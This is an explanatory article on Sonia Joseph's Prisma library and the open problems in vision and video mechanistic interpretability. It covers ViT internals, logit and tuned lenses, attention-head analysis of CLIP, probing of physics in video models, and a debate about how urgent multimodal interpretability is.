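# Sonia Joseph's Prisma project and its open problems in vision interpretability

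## What the 2024 post proposed and why it was disputed

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network arrives at its answers by examining its internal computation. Researchers developed most of the field's methods on language models. Prisma is an open-source library that adapts those methods to image and video networks.

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024) introduced the Prisma library on 13 March 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Sonia Joseph, a doctoral student at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, wrote the post in collaboration with Neel Nanda, whose TransformerLens library for language models was the template for Prisma. The project developed in Blake Richards's lab at Mila and in the community around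 MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers.

Joseph used the post to announce software and recruit newcomers. She showed some first results, offered mentorship, and listed open problems for them to work on. Her reason was that companies were releasing models that handle images as well as text, while interpretability research on anything but language lagged behind.

### How a vision transformer works

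Most of the post concerns the vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them with the transformer architecture used in language models. In ViT-B/32, a common mid-sized version, each patch is 32 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 7 × 7 = 49 patches. Each patch contains 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers, and one learned linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The network puts an extra learned vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence, for a total of 50 tokens. It also adds a learned position vector to each token, because the patch tokens don't otherwise record where in the image each patch was.

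The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network). Tokens exchange information only in the attention layers, while the MLP layers process each token separately. Each attention layer has 12 heads, and each head computes a relevance score for every pair of tokens. For each token, the head turns its 50 scores into positive weights that add up to one, then uses them to mix information from all 50 tokens. A head's weights for one image therefore form a 50 × 50 grid that a researcher can look at.

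Neither layer overwrites what it receives. If $X$ stands for the 50 token vectors entering a block, and LN for a step that rescales them, the block computes

$$X' = X + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(X)), \qquad X'' = X' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(X')).$$

This running sum is called the residual stream, and much interpretability work relies on it. Because the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added, a researcher can ask how much each layer contributed to the result.

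At the end, a classifier uses only the CLS token to produce 1,000 logits, the raw scores for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Information in the 49 patch tokens can affect these scores only if an attention head has already moved it into the CLS token.

CLIP, the other main kind of model that Prisma supported from the start, has no fixed list of categories. It is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector in the same space. During training the encoders process a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, and the training procedure compares every image with every caption by cosine similarity:

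$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Training uses a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per candidate category, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. The image encoder is often a ViT, so the same tools apply to its inner layers.

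### Where language methods stop working

Vision models are very similar in architecture to language models, and Joseph and Nanda thought that much of the language interpretability toolkit would carry over. But they compared vision interpretability to language interpretability seen "in a fun-house mirror" and gave several reasons for caution.

One difference is the direction of attention. In a typical language model, a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones, so information moves only forward through the text. A ViT has no such mask. A patch showing a cat's ear can draw on a patch showing its nose while the nose patch draws on the ear, and the exchange can happen again in the next layer. This makes it hard to tell which way information is flowing. Some well-known findings about language models also lose their clear meaning when applied to images. Induction heads, for instance, are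 attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, but an image has no "earlier" or "after".

Language models and ViTs are also trained differently. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a researcher can check a prediction at each one. A classifying ViT makes one prediction, from the CLS token, and its patch tokens have no training target of their own. This training doesn't guarantee that applying the classifier to a patch token will give a meaningful result, so the post's early finding that many patch tokens yield sensible class names was worth reporting.

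Images also lack a fixed vocabulary. A language model has a dictionary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, and researchers can translate an internal vector into entries from it. Joseph and Nanda give the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet's 1,000 classes can serve as a makeshift dictionary, but a poor one. In one of the post's pictures, the model labelled a group of children "abaya", a kind of robe, and Joseph suspected that their ethnicity had influenced the label.

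Smaller patches make a model more accurate but produce more tokens, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Halving the patch side from 32 to 16 pixels increases the number of tokens from 50 to 197, and each head's attention grid grows from 2,500 cells to 38,809. The post's interactive viewer could not easily display grids of that size.

Finally, vision transformers are trained in very different ways. Some learn from class labels, CLIP learns from captions, DINO learns from unlabelled images, and masked autoencoders learn to fill in missing parts of a picture. Joseph and Nanda suspected that each objective might produce its own internal patterns, and left this as an open question.

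The missing vocabulary is the most serious of these obstacles, because it affects what would count as an explanation. A larger grid is a minor engineering problem, and a researcher can impose one-way attention on a ViT as an experiment.

### The open problems

Joseph and Nanda sorted their problems into four levels. The "easy and exploratory" ones need little more than the demonstration notebooks. A newcomer could look for neurons with a recognisable role in TinyCLIP, a compressed version of CLIP. An online viewer called Mindreader shows which images most strongly activate each TinyCLIP neuron. One layer-5 neuron responds to legs and seems linked to a layer-6 neuron for feet. Other easy problems were to check whether a model identifies some ImageNet classes at earlier layers than others, and to plot how strongly a neuron fires across many images and count its false alarms and misses.

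The next level, "expanding techniques to new architectures and datasets", mostly involves repeating known analyses on new models or data. Joseph and Nanda suggested rerunning the main demonstration on TinyCLIP, or on a video transformer, where it is unclear how the model represents time. They also pointed to a set of finer labels for ImageNet, where a photograph of a man eating a burrito is labelled "burrito" although it also shows the man, his shirt and the cutlery on the table. Rob Graham, a core contributor to Prisma, had used an automatic segmentation model to outline individual objects in ImageNet pictures, so that researchers could match a neuron to a part of the scene.

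The "deeper investigations" require experiments. Joseph had found a single attention head whose output could switch a model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie, and she wanted someone to find the full circuit, the set of connected components behind the decision. Another problem was whether vision models have any counterpart to induction heads. A third concerned textual inversion, in which a user adds a made-up word to CLIP's text encoder and trains it on four to six pictures, such as photos of their own face. Joseph and Nanda asked how the model's internals change when it learns the new word.

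The "advanced investigations" include the broadest questions, such as how local information in the patches reaches the CLS token and why patches in CLIP's upper layers hold information about the whole image. Another is what register tokens store. These are blank extra tokens that give a ViT somewhere to keep global information, and adding them makes its attention maps much cleaner. A further question is whether CLIP is easier to interpret than an ordinary ViT, as many researchers assumed without proof.

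Training dynamics also belong to this level. In language models, a bump in the training curve marks when induction heads form, and Joseph and Nanda wanted to know whether ViTs go through similar phase transitions. Praneet Suresh, another core contributor, had found that tracking how well a model reconstructs images during training was a convenient way to spot these transitions.

The advanced list also includes the problem of whether CLIP contains circuits for visual reasoning tasks such as adding two apples to two apples. Joseph and Nanda warned that CLIP might be bad at CLEVR, a standard dataset of reasoning questions, and recommended building easier tasks first. Later evidence from related models supports their caution. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from 2025 or earlier, Rudman called the multimodal language models of the time "shape-blind". Their image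 encoders placed geometrically different shapes in the same region of the internal space, and the models scored close to zero when counting the sides of abstract figures. If an encoder loses the difference between two shapes, there may be no side-counting circuit after it to find.

Some problems on the list have a clear end point, such as a full cat-and-dog circuit that meets a rigorous definition. Many others are open-ended experiments, which suit newcomers but make it hard to say later whether anyone has solved the problem.

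### The library and its toy models

Prisma is built around HookedViT, a version of the vision transformer with access points called hooks throughout the network. With ordinary research software, a user who wants to see the output of one head in layer 7 has to write code to extract it. HookedViT records such values as the model runs and lets the user replace them mid-run. This supports the two basic kinds of experiment. In direct logit attribution, a researcher splits a final score into the amounts that individual layers or heads added to it. In activation patching, the researcher copies an internal value from one run into another to test its causal effect. At launch the library supported standard ViTs, TinyCLIP and a video transformer.

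Suresh and Yash Vadi also trained nine toy ViTs on ImageNet, hoping they were small enough for researchers to isolate single behaviours. Eight form two series, each with models of one to four layers. One series includes MLP layers and the other uses only attention. The ninth model has three layers and 32-pixel patches, which keep its attention grids small enough to view on screen. Similar models had been useful in language research, where researchers first understood some mechanisms in networks of one or two layers.

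Among the toy models with MLPs, top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct) rises from 16% with one layer to 33% with four. The attention-only models improve less, from 11% to 17%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so even the weakest model has learned a good deal, but the best still gets two images in three wrong. The toy models therefore seem reasonable for studying how heads pick up position or pass information to the CLS token, but doubtful for finding the mechanism that separates similar breeds of dog. A model this inaccurate may not have such a mechanism, so failing to find it there would be weak evidence about a full-sized ViT.

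The library grew quickly. Its developers added support for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), a blog post by one of the contributors, describes work on evaluating SAEs and on a built-in version of CLIP's text encoder. The contributor was also using Prisma to study adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that cause a model to misclassify it. By April 2025 the library covered more than 75 image and video models and came with more than 80 sets of trained SAE weights. Interpretability tools have since spread to vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. One example is Spectra, presented at the ACL conference in 2026.

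### Was the work "crucial"?

Joseph and Nanda had written that building up interpretability for modalities other than language was "crucial for safety and alignment", because future general AI would be multimodal. One commenter replied that it was odd to call branching out crucial when mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything really useful "in any domain or for any task". The commenter compared this to worrying that fusion research is too focused on one country when nobody has a working plant, even though the world will eventually need plants in many countries. The main obstacle, the commenter argued, was to show that the thing could be done at all, and they asked why a method that solved the problem for language would then fail for vision.

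The critic disputed only the urgency of work on a variety of models, and twice called it a reasonable way to diversify research. Joseph replied that she mostly agreed, and that the comment might change how she presented the project.

Another reader defended the field, arguing that the purpose of interpretability is to remove the mystery from AI models and that it had already explained in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The critic doubted this, and another commenter was also still "fairly confused" about in-context learning. The critic thought a useful method should do some specific task better than existing methods, at least in a test bed. In the critic's view, other interpretability work often met this standard, but mechanistic interpretability "basically never" did.

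The same defender also gave the differences between the two kinds of attention as a reason to study each modality separately. This only partly answers the fusion analogy, because it shows that particular tools need rebuilding for images, but not that a solution for language would leave vision unsolved.

One commenter made a better case for image models, without relying on urgency. Some insights may apply to all networks but be easier to find in images. The commenter argued that an image model is far smaller than a comparably impressive language model, so there is less to explain. Researchers also know exactly what some image models should output. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a picture and restores it, so it should return the picture it received. Nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word of a sentence, so researchers studying language models can judge only roughly whether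 a component is helping.

The commenter also argued that studying images would force researchers to learn to deal with unnamed concepts, a skill they could take back to language. People already have names for the parts of language, and interpretability researchers tend to look for those parts. They search for the circuit that identifies a sentence's indirect object, and never for one that identifies "frobnoloids", the commenter's invented word for a category that is useful to a model but has no human name. Images come with far fewer ready-made categories.

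Both arguments apply to Prisma less well than they first appear to. The commenter had mainly generative models and autoencoders in mind, while Prisma began with classifiers and CLIP. The commenter also hoped that working with images would break the habit of looking for familiar concepts, but the post's demonstrations still do this by interpreting patches using ImageNet's class names.

Joseph welcomed the argument and extended it, suggesting that vision may be the general case and language a special one, somewhat as abstract algebra generalises ordinary algebra. Language already divides the world in ways people find convenient, she argued, so a model trained on text starts out partly interpretable. Future systems may take in data that no human language has words for. She gave DINO as a current example. Because it learns without text, it may have fewer human biases than CLIP and be harder to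 understand, which could be a strength or a safety problem depending on the use. She described these ideas as intuitions she had yet to formalise.

Joseph returned to the subject after the summer of 2024, when she studied SAEs in vision models at MATS before joining FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as a visiting researcher. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* addressed two groups that knew little of each other's work. SAE research had largely developed on the safety forums, and most people at FAIR were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, though they had long experience with images and video and their own interpretability tradition. Joseph proposed combining the two groups' methods by using circuit experiments to establish what a component causes and CLIP's text encoder or a captioning model to describe the component in words.

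By then she was, if anything, firmer about priorities. In a note to LessWrong readers in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, she wrote that she was "pretty bearish" on putting language models ahead of other modalities. She partly conceded the critic's point about usefulness. She described steering a model through circuits of SAE features as largely speculative research, though she cited one practical result from language models, the removal of gender-related bias from a classifier.

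She also criticized her own field's standards of evidence. An SAE feature that responds to pictures of pie may have no effect on whether the model answers "pie", and only an experiment that switches the feature off can show whether it does. She considered many common claims about which layers are interpretable, or about how interpretability changes with model size, to be "folklore". To replace some of it with measurements, she and her collaborators had begun to build a labelled dataset with Pareto, a data-labelling company, so that researchers could check automatic descriptions of what a neuron does against it.

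## Decoding what each patch and layer represents

The simplest way to find out what a vector inside a ViT represents is to run the model's own classifier on it. Researchers call this the logit lens, and they first used it on language models. For a ViT, take the residual-stream vector $h_p^{(l)}$ of patch $p$ at layer $l$, apply the final normalisation step LN, and multiply by the classifier's weight matrix $W$:

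$$z_p^{(l)} = W\,\text{LN}(h_p^{(l)}) + b.$$

This gives a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the highest-scoring class is the reading for that patch at that layer. The procedure needs no training and amounts to deleting every later layer and treating the patch token as the CLS token.

Direct logit attribution uses the same classifier weights. Because the residual stream is a running sum and the classifier is linear, the final score splits into one term per component. (The normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the researcher fixes that number at its value for the image in question.)

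As an invented example, suppose a photograph gets a "tabby cat" logit of 8.0. The starting vector and the first ten blocks contribute 2.5, the eleventh block's attention layer 4.0, its MLP layer −0.5, and the twelfth block 2.0. If a single head supplied 3.1 of the attention layer's 4.0, that head is the obvious place to look next. The method counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector, so it misses any effect the component has by changing the input to later layers.

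### Cats, toilets and bagels

Joseph and Nanda applied the logit lens to every patch and displayed each reading as an emoji. On a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the final-layer readings were "cat" for the cat's patches and "toilet" for the toilet's patches. Together, the readings formed a rough segmentation map, although the model had not been trained to segment. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had reported something similar for CLIP.

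The readings also change with depth. At the input to block 9, the lens labelled the cat a dog, and it first gave "cat" at the input to block 10. Direct logit attribution on another example showed the model starting to separate tabby cats and collies from bananas at the eighth layer. Readings from the early layers were poor, and the fixed list of classes produced odd errors even at the end of the network, such as "bagel" for the centre of a green apple.

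Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) had already studied the same projection independently and more systematically in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They tested seven ViT variants on five images per class from a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, and counted how often a patch token's top-scoring class was the image's correct label. In the last block, this was true of 60.7% of patches in ViT-B/32 and 72.6% in the deeper ViT-L/16. The share of images with at least one correct patch was higher than the model's accuracy, so some patches score the correct class highest even when the model misclassifies the image.

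Their measurements suggest that the segmentation is less clean than it looks in the cat photograph. In ViT-B/32, the correct label came top for 71.9% of the patches that showed the labelled object, but also for 56.2% of those that showed its surroundings. The photograph is a favourable case because the toilet has its own ImageNet class. A patch of carpet or sky often takes on the label of the main object instead.

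Vilas and colleagues also tested where these labels come from. When they blocked attention between patches, the share of correct patches in ViT-B/32 fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, about chance. Blocking attention between the patches and the CLS token left that share unchanged. Blocking all attention between patches may have damaged the network in other ways, but a less drastic test also suggested that the labels depend on other patches. When they removed the object's patches from the input, 38.7% of the background patches still produced the correct label. A patch's "cat" label can therefore reflect its surroundings as much as its contents.

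### What a poor early reading means

A commenter on the 2024 post was surprised at how badly the lens worked in early layers. Joseph was too, and suggested that the layers might not share a basis, in which case the readings "may be misleading". If the lens decodes an early vector as "bagel", the network may not yet have identified the object, or it may have stored the information in directions that the final classifier can't use until later layers translate them. The logit lens can't distinguish these cases. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about noisy early readings in language models.

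Joseph and Nanda's list of open problems included a possible remedy, the tuned lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced it for language models. It adds a small learned translator at each layer, a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $c_l$, before the model's usual output step:

$$z^{(l)} = W\,\text{LN}(A_l h^{(l)} + c_l) + b.$$

Training brings the translator's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. If a tuned lens recovers "cat" from a layer where the plain lens gives nonsense, the layer contained that information in another form.

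Nobody appears to have published this test for a ViT classifier. *LookHere* (2024), on ViTs with directed attention, used the plain lens on patches. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applied it to the CLS token to find the layer where the correct class first ranks highest. The closest test is in *LatentLens* (2026), which studies image tokens inside language models that accept images. In that study, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing of language model and image encoder, and lowered it for the other three.

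Training a tuned lens on patches also raises a problem that language models don't have, because the lens needs a final prediction to match and only the CLS token's is trained. A translator trained to match that prediction would learn to predict the whole image's label from any patch, which would erase the segmentation map. Matching each patch's own final-layer reading seems more sensible. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a limitation that applies even in language models, where the translator can skip to the final answer and obscure the intermediate steps.

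A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's vectors, avoids the final classifier but can find information that the model ignores. Vilas and colleagues trained probes on each token position of ViT-B/32. In some inner layers the probes identified classes more accurately than the projection did, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. *Lab Note* (2026), a blog post with experiments on several pretrained ViTs, similarly concludes that probes can read class information from the CLS token early on, but that the network doesn't use it.

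### Pictures instead of class names

All these methods describe a vector with one of a fixed set of labels. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures instead. It studies CLIP ViT-bigG/14, an image encoder with 48 blocks of 16 heads each. This encoder is part of Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that can turn the encoder's output vector back into a picture.

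They began with an existing method, the Diffusion Lens, which sends an intermediate vector straight to the generator. Applied to the residual stream, it gave pictures that began to resemble the input at around layer 30. Applied to the output of a single head, it mostly gave similar-looking pictures unrelated to the input. Their own method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, isolates one head as follows:

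1. Run the encoder on the photograph and record the head's output, $x$.
2. Run it again on an image of random noise. Record the head's output there, $x^*$, and the outputs of all later heads and MLP layers.
3. In the noise run, replace $x^*$ with $x^* + 100\,(x - x^*)$, which exaggerates whatever the photograph changed in that head.
4. Hold every later head and MLP layer at its output from the noise run, so that the exaggerated signal can reach the end only through the residual stream.
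5. Give the encoder's final vector to the generator, which draws the picture.

The fourth step excludes any effect that passes through later components, which makes this a visual counterpart of direct logit attribution. The coefficient is large because low values gave noisy pictures, while values above 10 gave stable ones.

Takatsuki and colleagues first tested the pictures by removing heads and measuring how much the encoder's output changed. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the output more. This relationship was weaker for pictures from the Diffusion Lens. Some heads whose pictures closely resembled the input had little effect when removed, perhaps because later components compensated.

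In the second test, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted an object, such as a flower or a clock, onto ImageNet photographs. They used a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, to classify whether each head's picture showed the object as its main subject. They then removed the heads whose pictures did, working back from the last layer. This brought the encoder's output almost as close to its output for the original photograph as when they chose heads by directly measuring the effect of each removal. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads from each layer was less effective. This test is better evidence than the first because the pictures identified which heads carried information about the pasted object before any were removed.

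The visual comparison between the two lenses uses only eight ImageNet photographs. Multiplying a difference by 100 may change what the vector represents, and the generator can add details that the vector doesn't contain. The method also needs a generator matched to the encoder, which most ViTs lack. It works poorly on early layers, and Takatsuki and colleagues left individual patches to future work, so it doesn't yet provide a richer version of the emoji map.

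### How video models represent motion

The 2024 post had also asked how a video transformer represents time. Joseph returned to this question at Meta, with Blake Richards among her co-authors. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, examined two kinds of video encoder. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the internal vectors of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in the missing pixels. Neither has a final classifier to use as a lens, so the researchers trained probes at every layer.

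Their first task used IntPhys, a set of matched computer-generated videos in which one version is physically possible and the other is not, for example because an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and jumped to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one. Joseph and colleagues named this transition the Physics Emergence Zone.

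To see what changes there, they made 392 short videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Using probes, they could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the transition onwards. Before that point, information about direction is spread across patches and depends on their positions, so a probe trained on one half of the frame works poorly on the other. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 Large, single patches begin to contain enough information to decode the direction.

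Probes for detecting shuffled frames also show the jump, but probes for counting objects or classifying images do not. The jump therefore seems to occur in tasks that depend on whether a scene stays consistent over time.

Joseph and colleagues next tried to change the direction of motion that a probe reads. They trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until probes could no longer read the direction. They then altered the vectors along the dimensions they had found, aiming for a reading of 90°, and checked the result with a separate probe trained on different videos. The average gap between that probe's reading and the target fell from 82.9° to 11.9° when they used 20 probes, each covering two dimensions. With one to five probes, it stayed above 50°. In language models, researchers have controlled behaviour as complex as refusing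 a request with a single direction in the model's vector space. The experiment changes only what a probe reads and doesn't show that the model would predict a different motion.

The attention experiment gives stronger causal evidence. At the transition, some heads attend mainly to tokens nearby in space and time. The researchers blocked attention to nearby tokens only in the layers at the transition and measured three abilities, using ImageNet classification as a control that doesn't depend on motion. In the table, an $R^2$ of 1 means a probe predicts direction perfectly, and one time step covers two frames.

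| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible vs impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Combined: 3 patches, 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

ImageNet accuracy hardly changes in most of these conditions, so the damage is fairly specific to motion, though the widest combined block cut ImageNet accuracy to 11.2%. The two physical abilities fail under different conditions. Blocking nearby time steps reduces accuracy at judging physical possibility almost to chance but leaves direction largely readable, while the combined block does nearly the reverse. This fits the paper's finding that the dimensions used for the two tasks overlap no more than random ones would. A physics engine would compute an object's direction once and reuse it, but Joseph and colleagues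 found no sign of that here.

The decline after the middle layers can also limit the logit lens, because a lens built on the final layer detects only what is used for the output and can miss information that peaks halfway through and then fades. The middle third of the encoder also gave the best results when Joseph and colleagues trained new V-JEPA 2 predictors on the vectors from each layer and tested them on spotting implausible events. Even layer 0 did well, though, probably because the predictor can learn some of the physics itself.

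### Tests on other video models

Three months after the preprint, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reported steering VideoMAE-base, a 12-block model, with a single vector. Adding the vector to the model's tokens pushed the estimated probability that a video was impossible to 0 or 1. This need not contradict the finding that steering takes dozens of dimensions, because Alam steered the judgement of possibility, and the result that took 20 probes concerned the direction of motion.

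Alam found that two or three dimensions account for the possibility judgement, whereas Joseph and colleagues had estimated about 20. The two studies used different models, and Alam's probe reached only 70.1% accuracy, so it started closer to chance. Its accuracy also barely changed over the early layers, from 69.8% in layer 0 to 70.1% in layer 5. Because accuracy was already at its plateau in layer 0, the curve shows no transition, although Alam considers it consistent with one at a third of the model's depth. The result fits better with the earlier finding that small models of this family lack a reliable transition.

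Alam's steering result is also weaker than it looks. The added vector came from the layer-5 probe's weights, and the same probe measured the effect, so adding enough of the vector was bound to move the score. Adding it after layer 5 had no effect, but it could not have changed the layer-5 probe's score, whatever the model represents. This result therefore doesn't support Alam's interpretation that the physics is localised at layer 5.

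A more serious challenge to the decline towards the output comes from Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), who tested V-JEPA 2 on two newer benchmarks in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, using probes with a hidden layer. On pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, the probes got both answers right for 51.6% of pairs at a quarter of the network's depth and 86.3% at the final layer. On IntPhys2, a harder successor to IntPhys, the score rose from 16% at a quarter of depth to 54.2% at three quarters. They measured only four depths, so a jump at one third is compatible with the results, but the results don't support a general rule that physical information peaks in the middle. The high accuracies also don't carry over to every benchmark. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) found that linear probes on the largest V-JEPA 2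 reached only about 58% on IntPhys2, where guessing gets 50%.

Video generators seem to organise motion differently, as Joseph and colleagues had warned they might. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) examined three diffusion models, which produce video by gradually removing noise. Speed, direction and the strength of gravity became readable within the first blocks and stayed readable to the end. The information was concentrated in the 1–2% of tokens around the moving object, whereas in V-JEPA 2 direction is spread over many patches. The researchers could also reverse the direction of a rolling ball in the generated video by adding a probe's weights back into the model. The probe had separate weights for every token position, so this was a coordinated change across the whole clip.

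The layers where a probe reads physical information best may not be the ones that make a generated video physically plausible. *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, a 2026 paper on video diffusion models, disturbed each of the 30 blocks of a small generator, WAN-1.3B, in turn. Disturbing blocks 3 to 5 affected physical plausibility most, although physical information was easiest to read in the intermediate layers.

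## How attention heads move information between patches and the CLS token

Joseph and Nanda asked how information in the patches reaches the CLS token, which it can do only through attention heads. They started by looking at what individual heads attend to.

### What an attention map shows

The first layer's heads show geometric attention patterns. Joseph and Nanda named three of them the corner head, the edges head and the modulus head. The model receives its patches as a flat list, in which nothing marks a corner or the end of a row. In a 7 × 7 grid, neighboring patches in a column are seven places apart, so a head that tracks columns produces a stripe every seventh cell, which probably explains the name "modulus". Such heads can use the learned position vectors, but the model still had to learn the grid's layout during training.

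These patterns appear in the heads' relevance scores, before the model turns them into weights. Joseph and Nanda noticed that the scores sometimes look more orderly than the weights, and left the relation between the two as an open problem. The conversion explains part of the difference. The model exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so scores of 1, 2 and 5 become weights of about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94, and the gap between the first two nearly vanishes. Only the weights determine how much information the head moves, so a tidy pattern among low scores may have almost no effect.

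Even the weights give only half the picture. For token $i$, a head computes

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the value $v_j$ is the information the head takes from $j$. An attention map displays $A$ and leaves out $v$.

A head's attention pattern and its values can carry quite different information, as *Objects as Addresses* (2026) found in an independent study of eight pretrained ViTs. The study compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, such as two zebras, matching the distance and direction between the patches. It measured how often a same-object pair scored higher than a different-object pair, where guessing gives 0.5. The best attention-based measure reached 0.62 to 0.81, depending on the model, while similarity in the residual stream reached only 0.55 to 0.63. The values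 in the same heads were better at separating categories. A head's attention pattern can therefore distinguish two zebras even though the values it moves mostly encode their category.

Patches of one zebra also tend to draw on the same region of the image, which need not be the centre of the animal. This shared region links them more than attention to each other does, so looking only for attention between the patches would miss much of the connection. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra onto one background, each copy had its own region, and moving a copy moved its region too.

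### Splitting CLIP's image vector into parts

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, took both the weights and the values into account. Their work predates Prisma, although Yossi Gandelsman later collaborated with Joseph. They used the fact that CLIP's image vector is a running sum, and split the attention layers' share of it into one term for every layer $l$, head $h$ and token $i$:

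$$\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the CLS token's attention weight on it. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ maps the token's vector to the head's output, and $P$ projects the result into CLIP's shared image-caption space. Summing the terms for one head gives that head's contribution to the image vector, and summing the terms for one patch gives that patch's contribution.

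Most of the direct contributions came from the last four attention layers. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLP layers with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and doing the same to the earlier attention layers also changed little. Like direct logit attribution, though, this method doesn't measure how those layers affect the output through the late heads.

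Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan to label the late heads. It starts with a head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences generated with ChatGPT. For each sentence, it measures how much the match with the head's contribution varies across images, then picks the sentence with the most variation. It removes that sentence's direction from the data and repeats the search. For one head in ViT-L, the top sentences were about a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so the researchers labelled it a shape head. Other heads specialised in colours, textures, counting or geographical location.

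They tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to classify the bird by its background, so accuracy is poor for mismatched groups, such as water birds on land. The researchers replaced the direct contributions of the heads labelled as location heads with their averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads and kept the best result of five tries.

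| Model | Worst-group accuracy before | Change from removing location heads (points) | Change from best random removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | +11.9 | +6.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | +6.1 | −0.2 |

The labels clearly helped, most of all in ViT-L, which improved by 25 points. But random removal alone gained ten points there, so the full improvement doesn't measure how accurate the labels are. The largest model gained only six points.

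Gandelsman and colleagues segmented images by comparing each patch's contribution with a caption such as "An image of a dog" and marking the high-scoring patches as the object. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 65.7% for raw attention maps and 70.3% for the best earlier method tested. The mean overlap with the true outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 54.5%, compared with 43.8% for raw attention and 47.5% for the best earlier method. The improvement over raw attention suggests that attention maps lose useful information by ignoring the value vectors.

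CLIP's training compares only the finished image vector with the caption, never the output of a single head. Each head's contribution lies in the same space as the caption vectors because the finished image vector is a sum. These contributions often vary in ways people have words for, though nothing guarantees it. When the researchers reduced each late head in ViT-L to 60 sentence directions and averaged out everything else, accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. The sentences did better than equal numbers of common single words or random directions. CLIP's text encoder thus supplies much of the vocabulary that an ImageNet classifier lacks for describing its heads. The heads' names still depend on the pool of candidate sentences, to which the researchers added sentences about patterns they had already noticed, and some heads had no clear role.

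### The cat-dog head

Joseph and Nanda intervened on one head of an ordinary ViT. The model classified their photograph of a tabby cat and a Border collie as "tabby cat". In layer 11, head 4, the CLS token attended to the cat's ears and face, and the head mixed the values from those patches into a short vector for the CLS token. Patching only that vector changed the model's answer to "Border collie".

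This shows that, on this photograph, the information this head moved from the patches to the CLS token was enough to decide the answer, but not that the head made a large contribution. If the logits had been 8.0 for the cat and 7.6 for the dog, removing any head that added more than 0.4 to the cat's lead would have flipped the answer, and there might have been several such heads.

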